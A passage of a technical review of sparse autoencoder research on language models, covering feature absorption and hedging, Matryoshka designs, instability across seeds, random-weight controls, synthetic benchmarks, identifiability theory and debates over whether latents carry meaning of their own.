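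Training still favors absorption when the L1 penalty is replaced. With absorption, a JumpReLU SAE is penalized for one active latent instead of two, and a TopK SAE can use the freed latent to reconstruct something else. In a toy model with a general feature and a specific one, a BatchTopK SAE showed clear absorption even though its loss has no sparsity penalty.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary slightly, its latent still fired when the specific feature was also present, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. Some absorption can occur even without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

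### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the task of naming a word's first letter, which has known answers. They trained linear probes to recognise each letter from the residual stream, then looked for the SAE latents that best matched each probe.

One latent in layer 3 seems to represent "starts with S". As a classifier it has an F1 score of 0.81, where F1 is an average of precision (the share of its detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it detects). But it doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for "starts with S" classifies it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the first latent usually does,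 so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Switching off the latent for "short" made the model much less confident about the first letter. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before switching it off, the effect almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the latent carries information about the first letter and that the model uses that information.

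To measure how common this is, they counted a word as a case of absorption only if it met all of these conditions:

- The probe recognised the first letter, but none of the main latents for that letter fired.
- One other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other.
- That latent's decoder direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the paper on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The paper probably undercounts it, since the metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that attention has already copied the first letter to the token where the model answers.

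First letters may be an extreme case of absorption, because a wide SAE can have separate latents for many of the words that start with a given letter, but absorption affects other concepts too. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

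Absorption is a serious problem when a latent is used as a detector. If a latent for deception doesn't fire, the model may not be representing deception, or a more specific latent may have absorbed that case and fired instead. Examining the passages on which the latent fires most strongly can't distinguish these possibilities, because those passages don't include the cases where it doesn't fire.

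### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower SAE reduces absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, much as one with too low an L0 does.

The reason is again that a mixture has a lower average reconstruction error than either feature's own direction. If a single latent has to represent both "starts with S" and "short", it adds some of $v$ even on inputs where $v$ is absent. A higher L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, because $v$ occurs only with $u$, so mixing it in never makes the latent fire more often.

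Hedging can also affect the decoder bias, which may absorb part of a feature that has no latent of its own. In a toy model with two independent features and one latent, the latent learned one feature correctly, but the bias absorbed 0.2 of the other, which was present in 20% of inputs.

To look for hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should contain less of the new latents' directions after this training. The researchers measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

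In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an attribute used in links to style sheets and other files, as one would expect if this more general latent had been partly representing its most common specific case.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Using fewer active latents | Reducing reconstruction error |
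| Features involved | A general feature and a more specific one | Any correlated features |
| Latents available | Both features have a latent | Only one feature has a latent |
| Becomes worse with | Greater width | Smaller width |

These opposite effects of width mean that no choice of width can be relied on to avoid both problems in a standard SAE.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general latents intact in a wide dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes of the dictionary, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144 and so on up to all 65,536. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input without the latents after it:

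$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\|x-b_d-\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i\,d_i\Big\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest prefix and the latent for "short" is outside it. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest prefix reconstructs nothing of $u+v$, for a squared error of 2. If the general latent fires, the error is only 1. Absorption now increases the smallest prefix's error, so training favors keeping the general latent active. Common, general features tend to end up in the early prefixes, because those prefixes have to reconstruct the whole activation with few latents.

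Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK SAEs on the first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAEs. The Matryoshka SAEs needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAEs spread the information over three. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without affecting others, and about equally interpretable on an automated test. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs' scores on most tests improved or stayed the same, while those of other designs often fell.

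The SAE explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. The transformer's prediction loss with the reconstructions was similar, at least at higher L0. For someone who wants latents that match their labels, the benefit outweighs the slightly lower explained variance and longer training.

But the early prefixes are narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues propose giving the early prefixes less weight in the loss to balance the two. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix almost cancelled both effects.

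In Gemma 2 2B, using five prefixes and giving each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several measures over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. Higher weights did better on one test of removing misleading cues, though the reason is unknown. A single set of weights is unlikely to suit every feature, because the balance depends on how often the features occur together.

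### Latents that decompose into others

Sparsity can also lead a large dictionary to combine features that are not hierarchically related. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent. Only one latent then needs to be active, but blue and square are no longer represented separately. In their stitching experiments, some latents in the larger SAE were indeed similar to several latents in the smaller one.

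Leask and colleagues decomposed such latents by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE represented each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE using about four of its 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

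Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-SAE's directions were also similar to those of an SAE of about the same width trained directly on the transformer's activations. Leask and colleagues conclude that the units in a larger dictionary aren't necessarily more basic, and that researchers should choose the width that suits their task.

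The decomposition is incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Absorption could also account for part of the decomposition. If the latent for Einstein has absorbed the feature "starts with E", its decoder direction will include the direction for that feature, just as the latent for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S". The results are good evidence that this SAE's latents are not the simplest possible units, but they don't show that every SAE would have the same problem.

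### Different seeds

Two SAEs with the same width, training data and settings can learn different latents if different random seeds set their starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found similar instability in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs.

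ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found the same ordering on GPT-2 Small. At an L0 of about 32, one measure of consistency between seeds was 0.86 for ReLU SAEs, 0.79 for both TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and 0.69 for Matryoshka SAEs. So Matryoshka training seems to make general latents more complete but not more reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nothing in the method ensures the same latents recur across training runs.

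The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 30% is a share of latents, the consistency scores are not, and the models and SAEs differ. But neither result fits the idea that training finds one complete list of features regardless of initialization. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to decompose activation vectors, not as a list of the features the model really uses.

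Bricken and colleagues had earlier found contrary evidence when they trained SAEs on two one-layer transformers and found latents in one that closely matched latents in the other. Such latents have to be compared by when they fire rather than by their decoder directions, because the neurons of separately trained transformers don't correspond. Although Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are real, they thought these matches suggested that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

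These findings are compatible, because some latents may recur across seeds and even across models while the rest depend on chance.

### The atomic-features theory

Peng and colleagues offer an answer in their theory of atomic features, in which every activation vector is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed dictionary. Besides proving that this dictionary is unique under idealised conditions, they ask what an SAE that is too small for it will learn. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, with the features numbered from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers feature $i$ if

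$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither $m$ nor the total number of features. The sum on the right is the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. As $m$ grows, the sum shrinks and the condition includes rarer features. Latents for common features should therefore persist as the dictionary grows.

The guarantee is weak, since if frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, it ensures only that an SAE 16 times as wide recovers about four times as many features. Peng and colleagues found much more stability in their experiments than the guarantee implies. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which produce one vector for each text. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. Latents that fired on more texts were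 more likely to persist.

This is consistent with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The small dictionary's latents could all be common ones that every SAE learns. Agreement between two large dictionaries is a harder test because the rarer latents would also have to match, and most of those could still change with the seed.

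Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of decoder directions matched across these SAEs, compared with at most 15%, and usually close to zero, for principal component analysis. In the largest SAEs, about 11,000 latents, or about 8% of each dictionary, matched across the two embedding models, firing on similar texts with a correlation of at least 0.7. These include latents for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

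More surprisingly, the theory predicts that a general latent that disappears through splitting as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with texts that begin with the letter "a". The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on texts with four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
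| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each had absorbed part of the direction for "a". At 131,072, the general latent for "a" was nearly complete again, and the specific latents existed alongside it. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules and describe them as sums of the largest SAE's latents. They assume that the largest SAE has found the atoms, so their description isn't evidence that it has. The percentages in the table don't depend on this assumption.

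The general latent can return because absorption can cause reconstruction error. In the earlier example, both features always had strength 1. If "short" is twice as strong as "starts with S", the input is $u+2v$, but the absorbing latents reconstruct it as $2u+2v$, for a squared error of 1. Separate latents would reconstruct it exactly. The theory assumes that strengths vary in this way and that the SAE can use as many latents as the input has features, so using fewer has no benefit. In line with this, the general latent for "a" no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones.

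But all these results come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues call residual streams a natural next step. The evidence from residual streams so far is less encouraging, since Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider of the two Gemma Scope sizes they tested. This may be because L0 was too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue it is in most public SAEs. The SAE that Leask and colleagues decomposed had an L0 of only 42, though it was for a smaller model.

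Peng and colleagues' results suggest that training wider SAEs with more active latents should eventually provide both general and specific latents. Until someone shows that this works on residual streams, Leask and colleagues' advice to try several widths is safer for anyone using existing SAEs.

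## Whether the latents are the model's own features

The claim that an SAE has found a model's features could mean three things: that the latents summarise the activation vectors well, that they match variables the model uses, or that these variables form one definite list, which a good enough SAE would find. Good scores on the usual tests support the first claim, but it is less clear that they support the other two. Researchers can check this by running the same tests on an untrained transformer or on an SAE whose learning was restricted, or by using artificial data whose features they chose.

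### Transformers with random weights

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the SAE's latents fired on a single token, and automated interpretability scores clearly distinguished the shuffled transformer from the trained one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to deeper models. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained token vectors. A third used the model's weights from before training. As a harsher control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's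 vector with a new random one every time the token appeared.

Each latent's score measured how well a language model could use the latent's label to tell whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control with inconsistent token vectors scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained version, which agrees with the earlier result for a single layer. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for the trained and random versions.

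The latents of the trained and random models were not so similar. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8\approx2.1$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

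A random network can give an SAE something to find because it preserves structure that is already in the text. If a vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x=Dz$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z,$$

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths $z$ and new directions. In toy experiments, passing data through a random MLP even seemed to make it sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve such structure or add to it.

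The single-token latents of a random transformer therefore track the identity of the token, which is present in the activation vector, but they reflect nothing the model learned. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its later title describes their findings more accurately. They say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, and that average interpretability scores are a poor way to tell whether they do.

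Other tests can distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way most concepts in language are.

### SAEs with frozen random weights

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the control by keeping the trained transformer and preventing part of the SAE from learning. It uses three designs:

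- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. The SAE can only learn when each latent fires and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the program pulls back any direction that has moved too far.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder rows are random and never change. The SAE can only learn the thresholds for firing and what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

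Most of the experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. The main results look bad for SAEs because the frozen designs scored about as well as trained ones. The frozen designs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing.

Probing here means classifying text by the activation of one well-chosen latent, and guessing scores 0.5. The editing test takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts unchanged.

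The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds, are less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

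The frozen decoder almost matches the trained SAE at probing but is much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite. The frozen decoder in the table has directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activation vectors, so it isn't completely random. When its directions were drawn uniformly at random instead, it explained only 43% of the variance.

The editing scores should also be compared with a baseline of 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, which averages 0.5. One failed frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B, which explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.5, still scored 0.485 for editing. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. In layer 19 of Gemma, all the SAEs, including the trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test shows little about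 any of them there. The soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 in layer 12 is a real match.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two single runs have to differ by at least 0.035 in probing with one latent, or 0.016 in automated interpretability, before the difference is reliable. By these thresholds, the 0.03 gap in probing in the frozen-weight experiments could be noise, but the 0.03 gap in interpretability probably isn't. The comparison is rough because the thresholds come from a different SAE and the frozen-weight experiments average some scores over three seeds.

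Chanin also found that the probing test often can't separate similar SAEs that are both fully trained. When four variants of a Matryoshka SAE were each trained with three seeds, a different variant scored best with each seed. The test could easily fail to separate a trained SAE from a frozen one too. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five and needs a difference of only 0.004 to separate two SAEs, so it would be a better choice for repeating the frozen-weight experiments.

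Two other standard tests did even worse. One measures how well removing latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue, and the other measures whether removing latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, so earlier comparisons between types of SAE that rely on them deserve little weight.

### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

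The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest of the three controls, and *Sanity Checks* describes its directions as nearly fixed. A cosine of 0.8 sounds close to 1, but it allows an angle of about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction, the decoder direction can be

$$d = 0.8\,r+0.6\,v,$$

where $v$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. Training is free to choose $v$, which can make up 36% of the squared length.

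Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. For any given feature, the closest of the 73,728 starting directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with it by chance. Turning that direction toward the feature as far as the constraint allows raises the cosine to about 0.67. This is close to the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues use for calling two directions a match.

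*Sanity Checks* uses a probability calculation to argue the opposite. The chance that even one latent can reach a given feature's direction is less than $10^{-315}$. The calculation is right, but it applies only to an exact match. A latent could still point mostly towards a random direction and carry a large learned component.

The results under tighter constraints suggest that the learned component matters. When each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random starting direction, the learned component could have a length of at most 0.31. The SAE explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 for editing under this constraint, compared with 43% and 0.56 when the directions were frozen at their random starting values. Letting the directions move slightly therefore recovered most of the performance lost by freezing them.

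Freezing the decoder also leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent fires. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, so they hardly measure what is lost by freezing the decoder. The proper control for these scores is to freeze the encoder, which did worse, with only about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. That is still more than one might expect from random encoder rows, and it fits Heap and colleagues' finding that even random weights pick up structure in text.

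Another observation also motivated the soft-frozen design. After 5% of its training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. If the directions stay near those starting points throughout training, this could help explain why different seeds give different latents. But the experiments used 500 million tokens, while the public Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 4 to 16 billion, so longer training could move the directions further.

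These controls do not undermine the claim that latents summarise activation vectors well. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, across three layers of two models. They were significantly better in only 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Random weights therefore do surprisingly well on probing and editing, the tests that are supposed to show that latents match something in the model. *Sanity Checks* presents this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, and its evidence supports that narrower conclusion.

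### Artificial data with known features

Artificial data allow a direct test of whether an SAE finds the right features. *Sanity Checks* uses 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, with an average of 20 active at once. Its SAEs have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which match the data. A feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction is above 0.8.

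When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. *Sanity Checks* attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for other solutions.

In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 1 of 16 samples and the rarest in about 3 of a million. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Under this distribution, though, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still represent many of those that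 occur in a typical input. But it would be poor at finding rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher wants.

The test is also unusually crowded. When an encoder uses a dot product to read a feature of strength 1, the other active features add interference with a typical size of $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$. Dozens of absent features would look as strong as a present one by chance. An encoder that relies on dot products will therefore often confuse absent features with present ones, whatever its dictionary.

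*SynthSAEBench* is less crowded and in other ways more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once, so the corresponding interference is about 0.21. Some features are correlated, and many form hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only when its more general parent does. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because a language model probably has more features than any dictionary has latents.

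Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, used each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear classifier can detect these features better than the SAEs do. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer cases but give more false alarms.

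The SAEs make mistakes in *SynthSAEBench* even though everything in it is linear by design, so at least part of the problem lies in the SAEs. This weakens a common defence of their failures in real models, that language models may not represent everything as linear directions. Still, 0.88 is far better than the recovery of a few percent in the more crowded test. Nobody knows which of the two tests is closer to a real transformer.

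The benchmark also doesn't settle which type of SAE is best. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. *Sanity Checks* tested its four types on the same benchmark and ranked TopK first and Matryoshka last, but it used its own training settings and a different measure, the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

Matching-pursuit SAEs use a stronger encoder, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data best but had poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, which increased interference, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. They were fitting accidental overlaps between the features' directions, which is close to the risk that Bricken and colleagues saw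 in stronger methods.

### When theory guarantees recovery

Proofs that an SAE must find the right features depend on assumptions about the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple SAE with tied weights and no biases, and assumes that features occur independently. It proves that the best such SAE recovers the features when they are so sparse that practically no input contains more than one. Otherwise it can fail badly. For example, if an input combines three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the input's dot products with these directions are 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The SAE therefore reports only the first feature, at less than half its strength.

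Real activation vectors probably contain dozens or hundreds of features at once, far from this extreme. But real SAEs have biases and separate encoder weights, so the negative result doesn't carry over directly either. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a training algorithm that adjusts the biases does recover all the features under a particular statistical model of the data.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether separate training runs agree. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and latent activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If runs disagree, an SAE can't reliably find the model's own features, because the runs can't all be right. Agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct, though, because every run could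 make the same mistake. Absorption is a likely one, since the training loss rewards it.

They prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well while using different latents for the same input. To rule this out, they require that the length of a reconstruction roughly match the length of the latent activations behind it:

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2.$$

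Here $D$ is the dictionary, $z$ is a vector of latent activations and $\delta$ is a small number. The condition has to hold for combinations of latents that occur in the data. It fails when two latents that fire together have similar directions. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.8, and one encoder moves one unit of activation from the first to the second. The squared length of the change is 2 in the latent activations but only 0.4 in the reconstruction. Reconstruction error is therefore a weak signal of which of the two should fire. Feature splitting produces such pairs, for example among the three latents for base64.

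Nelson and colleagues also need features to occur in varied combinations. For each feature, there must be pairs of inputs that share that feature and no other. Language easily violates this condition, since any two inputs with the word "short" also share the feature "starts with S". Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem is even more demanding. It requires every combination of a given number of features to occur, but no word starts with both S and T.

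Guarantees that assume unlimited data have little bearing on a rare feature that appears a few hundred times in a training set, and SAEs tend to miss such features in the artificial data. The strictest theorems also assume exact reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve.

Some of these problems may be fixable. Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in several ways, including letting latents take negative values. Ordinary latents can't do this, so SAEs often learn two opposite directions for what may be a single variable. The new versions reconstructed activations better than standard TopK SAEs and were more stable between runs. But changing the SAE can't change the fact that some features always occur together, such as being the word "short" and starting with "s". In those cases, the data alone may not determine how to divide the features.

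### Features with more than one dimension

The theorems above also assume that each feature has one direction. Days of the week don't fit, because language models arrange them in a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue that some features need more than one dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite this paper as a reason that their benchmark may not represent every concept.

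Let $a$ and $b$ be two perpendicular directions of length one, and number the days from 0 to 6. A perfect circle would give day $j$ the vector

$$x_j=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right)a+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi j}{7}\right)b.$$

An SAE can reconstruct these seven vectors exactly in several ways. It could have seven latents, one for each day, with one active at a time. It could have four latents pointing along $a$, $-a$, $b$ and $-b$, with up to two active. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart would also work, because any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with positive strengths.

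The dictionary with seven latents is the easiest to interpret. Each latent has a clear label, such as "Tuesday", and would probably score well on every test of labels. But no single latent represents the order of the days. If a model computes what comes two days after Friday by moving around the circle, it uses the position in the plane, which the SAE has split across seven latents. A researcher could recover the circle by comparing the decoder directions, since those for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

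Each of the seven latents in this example corresponds to something real in the model, but that doesn't mean there is one definite list of latents. The number of latents depends on the SAE's width and sparsity, and nothing about the model makes seven correct and three wrong. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs in general as covering curved surfaces with flat patches. If many features are curved, the choice of patches will be partly arbitrary, and different SAEs can be equally good without agreeing. It isn't known what share of a language model's features are curved.

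### Does a latent have a meaning of its own?

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents are the parts from which the model builds meanings. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) illustrates this with printed words. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock. But the strips are parts of the printing and have nothing to do with what the words mean.

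People can often interpret latents, but Grindrod doubts that they are basic units of meaning. In the third sentence of *Moby-Dick*, four latents from Bricken and colleagues' SAE contribute noticeably to the word "growing". One is for forms of "grow", and the others are for "-ing" endings, words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The "grow" latent carries nearly all the word's meaning, so the SAE has hardly broken that meaning down into simpler parts. A random sample of latents from Gemma Scope includes ones for roofing materials and air conditioning systems, which aren't plausible building blocks for other concepts.

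Grindrod writes mainly about word meaning and considers two positions from an old debate in philosophy. According to atomism, each unit has its meaning independently of the others, while according to holism, meaning depends on relations between units. The usual practice of giving each latent its own label suggests atomism. Grindrod prefers holism and treats latents as further items in the same network of similarities as words. This requires that latents can be counted, which is a problem because there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that there is no reason to expect a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for this pair but is less convincing for quantities that vary continuously.

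The evidence on SAEs suggests that each view is right about a different aspect of a latent. Adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream has the same effect on the transformer whatever other latents are in the dictionary, but when the latent fires depends on those other latents. For example, the latent for "starts with S" does not fire on "short" because another latent covers that word, and it might have fired in a dictionary without that other latent. Its label is therefore incomplete unless one also knows which other latents the SAE has learned.
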